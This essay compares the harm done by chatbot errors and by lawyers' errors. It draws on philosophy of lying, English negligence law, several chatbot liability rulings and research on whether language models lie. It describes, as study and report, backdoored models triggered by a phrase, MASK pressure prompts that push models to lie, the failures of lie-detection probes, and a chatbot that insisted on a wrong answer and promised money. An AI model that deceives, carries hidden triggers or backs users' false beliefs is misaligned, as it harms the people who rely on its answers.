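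| | Lawyers | Chatbot, same number of questions | Chatbot, five times as many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Noticed in time | 420 | 60 | 300 |
| Lost claims | 180 | 240 | 1,200 |

When the chatbot and the lawyers answer the same number of questions, the chatbot makes half as many errors, but its errors cause a third more people to lose their claims. It would do less harm than the lawyers if people noticed more than 40 per cent of its errors. If it answered 50,000 questions, people would have to notice 88 per cent of its errors to bring the number of lost claims down to the lawyers' 180.

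The chatbot also gives 48,500 correct answers, many of them to people who could not have paid a lawyer, so the last column alone is not an argument against it. Someone who would have missed the deadline anyway loses nothing by asking it, but the risk rises slightly, from 1.8 to 2.4 per cent, for someone who would otherwise have seen a lawyer.

The outcome depends on how often clients notice errors, which none of these comparisons measured. Steyvers and colleagues found that ordinary readers could hardly tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, which suggests that clients would notice few of a chatbot's errors, but they did not test lawyers' answers the same way. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to notice, because they leave nothing in the text to check, and they made up most of GPT-4 Turbo's errors in San Francisco.

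The "more surprising" errors that Amodei described could be easier or harder to catch. A bizarre claim is easy to spot, but an error can also be surprising because it occurs in a task that people thought too simple to check. In the same month as his remark, a lawyer representing Anthropic apologised in court because Claude had got names and titles wrong in citations for a filing.

People who know about the problem also miss errors. Axios mentions *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, in which the *New York Times* found several made-up or misattributed quotations. Checking everything can use up the time the tool saved. Axios also cites March 2026 research on service workers who passed on AI-generated content unchecked, mainly because nobody around them was paying attention to the errors.

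## Does either speaker intend to mislead?

The ferry client loses her claim whether or not her lawyer meant to mislead her when he told her "three years". But she would forgive a memory lapse more readily than a lie. Anyone who excuses a chatbot by saying that people make mistakes too is relying on that difference.

On the usual philosophical definition, set out in James Mahon's standard survey, to lie is to tell someone something you believe to be false, with the intention that they believe it. This excludes jokes, because a comedian doesn't expect the audience to believe him, although Augustine at one time counted every knowing falsehood as a lie, even one in a joke. The statement need not be false. If the lawyer thinks the deadline is two years and says "three" so that the claim will lapse, he is lying even if Parliament changed the deadline to three years last week.

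A confabulating adviser does not lie, because he believes what he says. This is why Moscovitch's phrase "honest lying" is a paradox. His patient HW said false things about his marriage, but he was not withholding a truer account.

The definition does not settle every case. A lawyer who has no idea what the deadline is, and says "three years" to avoid looking ignorant, believes neither that the answer is true nor that it is false. In a dispute about trams, English judges had to decide how to treat such a speaker.

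### From fraud to innocent error

In the 1880s the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power, but it first needed the consent of the Board of Trade. The directors assumed the Board would consent, but it largely refused. The company failed, and a shareholder named Peek, who had relied on the prospectus, sued the directors for deceit. In *Derry v Peek* (1889) the House of Lords decided in the directors' favour because they had honestly believed the statement.

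Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it is true, or makes it recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He regarded recklessness as a form of not believing, since a person who doesn't care whether something is true has no real belief in it. A good motive is no defence. Someone who believes a false statement on poor grounds does not commit fraud, although very poor grounds may make a court doubt that he believed it.

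Negligent and innocent statements rank below fraud. A statement is negligent if the speaker believes it but has not taken reasonable care over it, and innocent if he believes it on reasonable grounds. The ferry lawyer's statement could be any of the three.

| How he came to say "three years" | Does he believe it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| He knows that it is two and wants the claim to lapse | No | Fraudulent |
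| He knows that he has no idea and picks a figure | No | Fraudulent, because reckless |
| He guesses without noticing that he is guessing | Yes | Negligent, if a careful lawyer would have checked |
| He misremembers the figure or learned the wrong rule | Yes | The same |
| He asked where she fell, and she said only "on some stairs" | Yes | Innocent, if he had no reason to ask more |

Most of the professional errors that researchers have measured seem to belong in the lower part of the table. The Canadian financial advisers put their own savings into the funds they recommended, so they were not frauds, though a court might still find them negligent. The two tax preparers who knowingly left out a client's side income are an exception, but they meant to deceive the tax authority rather than the client, who had seen his refund calculated with and without that income.

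A lawyer who knowingly guesses and one who guesses without noticing give the same answer with the same lack of knowledge, but only the first commits fraud, because he is aware that he doesn't know. In practice, awareness comes in degrees. A lawyer who is 60 per cent sure of his answer probably believes it, but if he states it without qualification, he misleads his client about how sure he is.

### Does a chatbot believe anything?

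Every grade on the scale depends on what the speaker believed, so the scale applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot has beliefs or something that functions like them.

One argument against this is that a chatbot does not say anything. As Fisher (2024) points out in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, philosophers usually hold that a speaker has said something only if he had the right intentions. Stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but nobody has offered a greeting. If a language model has no intentions, its "three years" is an arrangement of words that the client reads as a statement. It could then be false, but not insincere. Marcus likewise concludes that models cannot lie, because they have no intentions.

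The comparison with stones leaves out a lot. Fisher herself notes that developers design chatbots to give relevant answers, and that a user who asks for the capital of France gets the information that it is Paris, whether or not anything intended to convey it.

The case that models have something like beliefs starts from how they use information. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, give the example of a model that names Paris as the capital of France and also gives directions to Paris when asked how to get from the south of France to the capital. They cite research that found an internal map of the board in a model trained on moves in the game Othello, and structured representations of time and place in the Llama 2 models. They acknowledge that people still dispute whether any of this is belief in the human sense. For their purposes, they define a model's belief as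 the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently.

By that definition, the chatbot believes the deadline is three years if it repeats that figure when the client rewords her question, and puts the last filing date three years after the fall when she asks for a timetable. A model that answers "two" when she is described as a ship's passenger and "three" when she is described as a woman who fell on some stairs does not have a consistent belief about her claim. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so it had no consistent belief about that either. Many hallucinations are inconsistent in this way, so even someone who thinks models can have beliefs can deny that a particular false answer expressed one.

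Lying also requires an intention, which is harder to establish. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Such a model might be deceiving its users strategically or carrying out what Smith and Chughtai call a "conditioned reflex". To tell which, we would have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith and Chughtai think this is difficult to determine for current models, and that in the worst case the evidence may be unable to settle it.

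### Talk without concern for truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that we can classify a chatbot's output without settling what it believes. Their paper, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, takes the word "bullshit" from an essay by Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted on Language Log, that the bullshitter "may not deceive us, or even intend to do so", about the facts. He does hide that he isn't trying to get them right. Fisher's example is a politician who tells an audience that the people of their town make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that is true.

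Frankfurt sometimes describes bullshit as speech by someone indifferent to the truth, and sometimes adds that the speaker must be misrepresenting what he is up to. Hicks and his colleagues turn this into a distinction between "soft" bullshit, which requires only the indifference, and "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.

Hicks and his colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, and argue that it does so whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it has some, they come from its design, which was meant to produce text like a person's. Such text is often true because people write more truths than falsehoods, but a human bullshitter also says many true things, so, on their account, ChatGPT bullshits even when it is right. One objection is that a stone has no concern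 for truth either. They reply that a stone doesn't produce text that looks like a statement of fact.

Hicks and his colleagues make a more tentative case for hard bullshit, which they admit depends on disputed theories of mind. Developers refine a model by keeping changes that improve its performance, much as a breeder selects animals, and some philosophers think such selection can give a thing purposes. If so, ChatGPT's purpose is to pass for an ordinary conversation partner with its own beliefs and aims, and pursuing it would be an attempt to mislead people about what it is doing.

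Frankfurt's bullshitter closely resembles Lord Herschell's reckless speaker, since neither believes what he says or cares whether it is true. English law therefore ranks bullshitting a client about a deadline with fraud, so the Glasgow philosophers' comparison of chatbots to bullshitters is much harsher than a comparison to people who make honest errors. But soft bullshit also includes statements by things that are incapable of caring about the truth. Under *Derry v Peek*, a speaker is to blame if he could have formed an honest belief but didn't trouble to, and it is hard to extend that blame to a program that may be incapable of belief.

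David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied in 2025 that "bullshit", like "hallucination", describes the machine as if it were a person. Their objection is strongest against hard bullshit, which requires a speaker with an agenda. It is weaker against soft bullshit, because Hicks and his colleagues define that by the absence of an attitude, and a thing without a mind has no attitudes. The word still suggests a person, though, since outside philosophy people use "bullshitter" as an accusation.

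Fisher tries to define bullshitting in a way that doesn't require a person. On her account, a model bullshits if it answers a factual question with a claim it has not first assessed for truth. Whether a model bullshits therefore depends on how its developers have built it. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It described onlookers laughing and photographers catching the moment. When she asked the same question in November, it replied that there was no record of any such incident. Fisher thought that ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers.

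One changed reply cannot show that, because further training could have made a denial more likely without adding any check. Her definition is more convincing for a chatbot that searches for the statute before it answers, since it has at least consulted something that bears on the truth.

The selection argument also counts against its proponents' conclusion. Developers who want a high score on a factual benchmark keep the changes that produce more correct answers. If selection gives a model its purposes, being right is now one of them, alongside sounding like a person. Because the usual scoring also rewards guessing, it selects for trying to be right and against admitting doubt. A person with those habits would be an overconfident guesser, not someone who doesn't care what the answer is.

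In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that neither Fisher nor Gunkel and Coghlan fully answered the Glasgow paper on its own terms. He objects that the paper's argument has implausible implications, and that calling chatbot output bullshit is counterproductive in universities, where it undermines efforts to teach students to use the tools less harmfully.

### Scott Alexander's guessing student

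In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares AI hallucination to guessing in an exam. He recalls filling in "C" on multiple-choice tests whenever he didn't know the answer. He never wrote "Thomas Edison" for every inventor he had forgotten, though he thinks it would have been right one time in ten. He also didn't make up whole essays with invented historians, because the tiny chance of a better mark wasn't worth the embarrassment. A language model feels no embarrassment, and its training has occasionally rewarded even wild guesses.

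Comparing AI models to students who make up answers explains invented citations better than comparing them to people who misremember, because a student who makes up a historian hasn't misremembered one. The student comparison also fits the finding that models guess much less when their instructions let them say "I don't know".

Alexander's claim that wrong guesses go unpunished in training needs correcting. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that in the first stage of training, a model gives a probability to every possible token rather than naming one. Its penalty depends on the probability p it gave to the token that actually came next, and is usually −ln p. Suppose that one person in a hundred is called Smith, and a model completing "my friend Mr." gives "Smith" a probability of 99 per cent instead of 1. It has to divide the probability of every other surname by 99. Compared with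 a model that gave "Smith" 1 per cent, its penalty is lower by ln 99, or about 4.6, in the one case in a hundred when the name is Smith, and higher by the same amount in the other 99. This stage therefore punishes false confidence severely. The bare guess appears when the software picks one name and prints it without the probability, and the later scoring of whole answers gives developers little reason to have the model add a warning.

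A guess is also honest only if the other person knows that it may be a guess. Examiners expect guessing on a multiple-choice test, so it deceives nobody. A lawyer who guessed at the answer to a client's question without saying so would be the reckless speaker described in *Derry v Peek*. Alexander's student who invents an essay is closer to the lawyer than to the test-taker, because he hopes the teacher will think he has read the historian.

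Alexander first planned to call his 2026 essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends persuaded him to drop the word "lies", arguing that the model is giving its best guess. His evidence is that researchers who look inside a model while it hallucinates find activity in features related to deception. He infers that the model "knows what it's doing". Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI*, an earlier essay, also treated hallucination as a kind of lie, told because "I don't know" doesn't sound helpful enough.

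Research on lying in language models does not support such a strong inference, because much of it studies models that have been told to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) compared a plain question about the capital of Australia with the same question after the words "Tell a lie". It found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the lie partly formed in the network's middle layers before the first word of the answer. This is evidence of a process that produces a false answer on request. A model that makes up a birthday has not been asked to lie and may never have learned the true date.

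Lie detectors for models are usually "probes", simple formulas that researchers fit to labelled examples and apply to the numbers inside the network. What a probe detects depends on those examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes. The developers of one had instructed a model to be honest or deceptive about the locations of cities and then asked it "Did you lie?", while others used plain true and false statements. A probe fitted to plain statements may respond to falsehood whether or not there is any deceit. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that probes often fail when the wording changes from positive to negative, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activity. It also criticizes earlier benchmarks for often confusing a model's lack of knowledge with deception. Alexander's claim depends on distinguishing the two.

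Researchers who try carefully to separate a model's lies from its errors find it difficult. *Truth is Universal* (2024) tested a model in 26 scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. One of the researchers then sorted the replies by hand, with separate categories for ambiguous truths and ambiguous lies, partly because the model's hallucinations sometimes made it unclear whether a reply was true.

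Even a signal that accompanied every hallucination would not prove that the model knew it was hallucinating. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten cites two brain-scanning studies, from 2001 and 2004, in which brain activity differed between true and false memories although people were equally willing to call both true. They could not report the difference their brains registered, so we would not call them liars. Anthropic's account, in which a familiar name suppresses a model's default refusal to answer, also explains some hallucinations without deception. Alexander therefore has good reason to call many hallucinations guesses, but he has not shown that the model, like his student, knows it is guessing.

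### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Researchers can look for lies without reading a model's internal activity if its answers to neutral questions can stand in for its beliefs. Ren and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built a test called MASK to do this. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Another language model identifies the answer in each reply, and a program compares the answers.

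Suppose that a ferry company runs the chatbot and instructs it to discourage claims. With invented answers, MASK would classify its replies as follows.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Does it count as a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Three years | Yes | Yes |
| Three years | Three years | No | No |
| Three years | Two years | No | Yes, although it is true |
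| Sometimes two, sometimes three | Three years | No consistent belief | No |

An ordinary hallucination falls in the second or fourth row, where MASK records no lie. Separating accuracy from honesty matters because developers have often presented factual accuracy as honesty. A model that has learned more facts will make fewer false statements, but the added knowledge doesn't make it less likely to contradict what it has learned.

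Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list rates for ten of them, which lied in 27 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 per cent (Grok 2) of examples. None of the ten was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, because models also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. These models are old, and the prompts were written to produce lies, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would lie to a client who asks a plain question.

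Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate and somewhat less honest. The rank correlations were 0.87 and −0.60, where 1 means two rankings match and −1 means they are reversed. The scoring may explain part of the honesty result, because it can only count a lie when a model has a consistent belief to contradict, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often.

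After GPT-4o replied, they also removed the pressure and asked it about what it had said. Its admissions matched their labels in 84 per cent of the cases they had marked as honest or lying. They take this as evidence that the test measures lying. It at least suggests that the model, once out of its assigned role, could recognise its statement as false. But a model can do that by rereading the conversation and comparing it with what it has learned, which would not reveal what produced the statement.

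MASK doesn't test for intention. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which the false statement could plausibly deceive somebody, and they treat the intent as part of the situation. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the prompt types, which show how much this assumes. In some, the model continues a draft that already contains falsehoods, or writes disinformation because the user asks for it. A person who did this for a client would share the blame, but the plan to deceive would be the client's. Other prompts come closer to ordinary lying, because the model receives private facts and encouragement to tell the user a different story, or has to confirm a falsehood it has already told.

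Another result does suggest something more stable than obedience to a prompt. When the researchers asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, the models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes also lied less on MASK. This is a correlation between two sets of answers, and training could have shaped both, but upbringing can similarly shape both the preferences and the behavior of honest people.

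Later work has mostly tried to detect lies from a model's internal states, with mixed success. In 2026, Anthropic described earlier results as discouraging because detectors that worked on one type of lie failed on others. Its researchers suspected that this was because the detectors had learned from artificial examples, so they collected lies that models produced on their own in 12 settings. They also warned that a lie detector judges only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. A chatbot that discussed the ferry client's claim at length but left out the deadline would mislead her just as badly.

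### What developers intend

The people who build a chatbot have beliefs and intentions, whether or not the chatbot does. The Glasgow philosophers argue in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that treating programs as agents may shift the blame away from programmers and users. Developers decide which answers training rewards, and OpenAI has published the argument that the usual scoring rewards guessing. The company's models differ widely in how often they decline to answer, so developers have some control over how often a model guesses.

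A developer who releases a model therefore knows that it will give false answers at some rate, and has chosen to accept roughly that rate. But the developer does not know that the ferry client's answer is wrong, just as a newspaper editor who expects some errors in every issue does not know which articles contain them. Accepting some errors also does not show a wish to deceive. A developer may reward answers over refusals because customers dislike refusals or because rivals do well on the same benchmarks, and still want every answer to be correct. If raters prefer a confident tone, training can make a model sound surer than its record justifies without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

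*Derry v Peek* concerns a person's attitude to a statement he makes himself, so it fits this situation badly but fits a company's claims about its product much better. Executives who advertise a chatbot as a reliable source of legal advice are in the same position as the tramway directors who issued the prospectus. They are not frauds if they believe the claim, however poor their grounds, but they may be if they have seen test results that contradict it or don't care what the results are.

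A business can also use a chatbot to mislead people deliberately. If the ferry company knew that passengers had two years to claim and instructed its chatbot to tell them they had three, the company would be lying to the client, whether or not the chatbot believed anything.

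## Who answers for false advice?

The ferry client's lawyer may have to compensate her even if he honestly believed the deadline was three years, because honesty is no defence to negligence.

For decades after *Derry v Peek*, English law offered little to people who lost money by relying on a careless statement, unless they had a contract with the speaker. The House of Lords changed this in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency had asked a customer's bank whether the customer could pay its bills. The bank gave a favourable reference, the customer went out of business, and the agency lost money. The judges said someone with special skill may owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on his advice, even if that person paid nothing for it. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

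A professional has to show the skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession. Inexperience does not lower this standard. A professional can meet it and still be wrong, as when the law on a point is unclear and a careful lawyer gives advice that a court later rejects. The ferry deadline is an easier case because anyone who opens the right statute will find it.

In *Bolam* (1957), an English case about hospital treatment, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. Judges have since said that they can reject a practice that has no logical basis. Comparing a professional with his colleagues works well against a lawyer who forgets a deadline, but less well when a whole profession shares a mistake. An adviser who recommends expensive funds can point out in his defence that most of his competitors do the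 same.

If the lawyer was negligent, an English court will estimate what the lost claim was worth. If the client had a 70 per cent chance of winning £20,000, she would receive £14,000. Solicitors' firms in England and Wales must carry insurance, so she can collect even if the firm is short of money. Most American states don't require lawyers to have it. The solicitors' regulator can also discipline the lawyer, and its rules require him to tell the client openly that something has gone wrong and to put it right if he can.

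Liability for negligent advice does not depend on an intention to mislead, so a chatbot's lack of intentions does not settle whether somebody must pay for its errors. But negligence requires someone who owed a duty and failed to meet it, and a program has no money, holds no licence and cannot be a defendant. Employers are ordinarily liable for their employees' carelessness, but that rule requires an employee who was careless. With a chatbot, the court has to decide whether the company that built it, the company that put it on a website, or the person who passed on its answer was careless.

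### A company's own chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying his ticket. He bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him.

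Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he had lost money as a result. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. An Air Canada employee had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". Rivers thought it was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another.

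Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website. Many later accounts present his paraphrase of the argument as the airline's own words.

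The finding that Air Canada was careless rests on very little evidence. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how it checked the answers, so Rivers had nothing to weigh in its favour. A company with good test records might have won. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* therefore overstates the decision when it says companies are liable for whatever their AI systems tell customers. It also says a model made up the refund policy to fill a gap. But Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An older program with an outdated script could have given the same answer, and Rivers's decision did not depend on which technology the airline used.

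Rivers made two mistakes of his own. The two fares he lists, $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36. He also added up the parts of one reduced fare as $474.23 instead of $464.23. Both mistakes favoured the airline, so Moffatt received $650.88 in damages instead of the $670.88 that the tribunal's method gives. With interest and fees, the total order was $812.02.

Hedley (2024), in a message to other private law specialists titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the case a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Courts elsewhere need not follow it. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, the South African lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha think South African courts may well reason the same way, but they know of no reported case there.

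The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders support this principle. They argue, as relayed in *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by writers it had hired, and should not escape liability by using a program instead. If the ferry company's website tells the client that she has three years, her position is therefore much like Moffatt's. She faces more obstacles if the advice comes from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

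| What the client must prove | Against her lawyer | Against the ferry company | Against a general chatbot's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | She is his client | She is its customer | Unsettled |
| Carelessness | He did not check the statute | It did not check its chatbot's answers | Depends on its efforts to reduce errors |
| Reasonable reliance | Easy to show | Easy to show, if the court follows *Moffatt* | Disputed because of the warnings |

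### A general chatbot

The best-known American ruling on a general chatbot concerns defamation law, which protects the person a false statement is about. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. Its answer included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false and never published it, the ABA Journal reports, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

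In May 2025 the judge decided for OpenAI on three grounds, which Tedone (2026) describes as independent: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault, and Walters had suffered no loss, as he conceded.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the claim was too weak for the ruling to settle much. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had seen its warnings, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. The ferry client may not know of any such reasons to doubt the answer to her question. Goldman also points out that if warnings alone defeat such claims, there is little point in bringing more of them.

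Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would make false statements. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every error however much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had to show what a reasonable company would have done differently, but offered no evidence of it. OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in trying to prevent errors. Goldman objects that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard, so it will nearly always meet it. The *Bolam* test has a similar weakness, but a profession has thousands of members whose practice can be compared.

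In terms quoted by AEI, OpenAI tells users to check its output and not to treat it as their only source of facts. This warning resembles the disclaimer that protected the bank from liability in *Hedley Byrne*. British law has since changed, and judges can now disregard an unreasonable disclaimer. In *Smith v Eric S Bush*, the House of Lords disregarded one because the buyer of a modest house had relied on a surveyor's careless valuation. The judges considered, among other things, whether she could realistically have obtained other advice. The ferry client might argue that she asked a chatbot because she could not afford a lawyer. The developer could answer that the house buyer paid the surveyor's fee, whereas the ferry client may have paid nothing.

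The Regional Court of Munich was stricter about warnings in May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), none of the web pages cited in the summaries made that connection. Google argued that users could check the sources themselves. The court rejected this argument, treated the summaries as Google's own statements, and ordered the company to stop making them.

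The order was preliminary and did not award damages, and The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google planned to appeal. A Berlin court had taken the opposite view in a different context, holding that an AI Overview is just another form of search result. Marcus, who welcomed the Munich ruling, argues in *Google liable for hallucinations* that companies cannot advertise their systems as cleverer than people with doctorates and then blame users for believing them. His argument is strongest where a company's advertising and its small print give different impressions of the same product.

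A Chinese court ruled for a chatbot's developer in January 2026. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* describes a user who asked the chatbot about university admissions in June 2025 and got a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted it was right, promised him ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did. The judges held that a program has no legal standing to make a promise on the developer's behalf. They also held that the developer had to take reasonable technical measures and warn users prominently, but did not have to guarantee that each answer was correct.

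The Hangzhou and Canadian rulings differ less than they seem to. Air Canada used a program on its own website to give information about its own fares, which it could have checked. The developer in the Hangzhou case offered answers on every subject, and nobody could have expected it to check them all beforehand. A question about a ferry deadline is more like the Hangzhou question about a campus address than the one about Air Canada's fares.

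### Advice without a licence

Some claimants avoid the question of care by arguing that a chatbot should not give professional advice at all. In March 2026 the American branch of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois. According to the National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim and given up any right to sue again. Her lawyer later told her, correctly, that she could not reopen the case. Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and received an answer that supported her. She dismissed her lawyers and, by the insurer's count, made at least 44 court filings with ChatGPT's help.

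The insurer is seeking $10.3 million from OpenAI and accuses it of practising law without a licence, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026). The bad advice was given to a woman who then used it against the insurer. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that the insurer relied on an old law written for unlicensed individuals, rather than Illinois's later 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which seems to fit. The case was still pending in October 2026. By then, OpenAI had prohibited users from relying on ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. This rule may help OpenAI in court more than it changes what people ask.

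Other claimants say that ChatGPT's medical answers caused harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor blames ChatGPT for his delay in seeking care before a massive blood clot in his lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. OpenAI may dispute both the advice and its effect. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that eight American states have also sued the company under consumer protection laws.

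Legislators have tried to write clearer rules. A New York bill, S7263, would let users sue over "substantive" chatbot advice that only a licensed professional may give. It would apply to whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not to a developer that merely licenses the technology (Yolin, *New York Bill Would Create Liability For Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, 2026). Telling users that the adviser is a machine would not remove liability. As of May 2026, neither house had passed the bill, according to the law firm Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026). Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee have narrower laws on mental health services.

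A licensing rule prohibits right answers along with wrong ones. Under such a rule, the ferry client could sue over "three years", but a chatbot would also be less likely to tell another passenger that she has two years, even if she had no other way to find out. Negligence law is slower and less certain, but it penalises only careless errors that cause damage.

New York legislators also proposed requiring every generative AI system to warn users that its output may be inaccurate, after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several of them. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November 2026 because it would also have covered artistic work that nobody takes as fact and might have breached constitutional speech protections. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) also reports that OpenAI and Meta's trade groups had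 lobbied against the bill, although after the *Walters* ruling such warnings may protect companies as much as users.

### Professionals who pass on inventions

Responsibility for a chatbot's error is much easier to assign when a professional has put his name to it. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury filed a brief citing at least six judgments that ChatGPT had invented. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such rulings compiled by the French researcher Damien Charlotin, the claimant's lawyers stood by the judgments after the airline's lawyers could not find them. The claimant's lawyers then filed what they said were copies, which also came from ChatGPT. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

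Castel found bad faith mainly because of what the lawyers did after the challenge. By then they had good reason to doubt the cases but kept insisting on them, which turned an honest, careless error into something closer to Lord Herschell's recklessness.

In June 2025 the English High Court considered two such cases together as *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited judgments that did not exist in a housing dispute. In the other, the client had researched the law himself with the help of AI, and his solicitor had filed the results without checking them. The judges found it extraordinary that the solicitor had relied on his client for legal research. They referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that anyone who files invented cases risks prosecution for contempt of court. They also expected senior lawyers to take practical steps to prevent such filings, because published guidance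 had clearly not been enough.

These duties are older than chatbots. LLRX's *It's Not the AI. It's the Lawyer* points out that American federal rules already require lawyers to make reasonable enquiries before signing a filing, and that professional rules require them to be competent and to correct false statements of law they have made to a court. On this view, the real fault is signing a document unread, and the word "hallucination" makes that fault sound technical. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies the existing rules to generative AI, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the tools they use, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task.

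Judges have lost patience with lawyers who file AI errors. In May 2026 a Louisiana lawyer admitted that a clerk had found invented quotations in a draft that Claude had written. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge fined him $1,000, ordered him to take a course and wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". Large firms make these errors too. Sullivan & Cromwell, an old Wall Street firm, apologised to a judge in April for about three dozen mistakes, some of them clerical, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026).

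Consultants answer mainly to whoever pays them. In 2025 Deloitte repaid part of its fee to the Australian government after an academic noticed that a report on the welfare system cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model. The department said the recommendations still stood. That may be true, but a reader of the first version could not tell from the text which claims rested on real evidence.

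By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334 cases worldwide in which a court dealt with hallucinated material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a fall during the year.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| October to 23 November | 117 |

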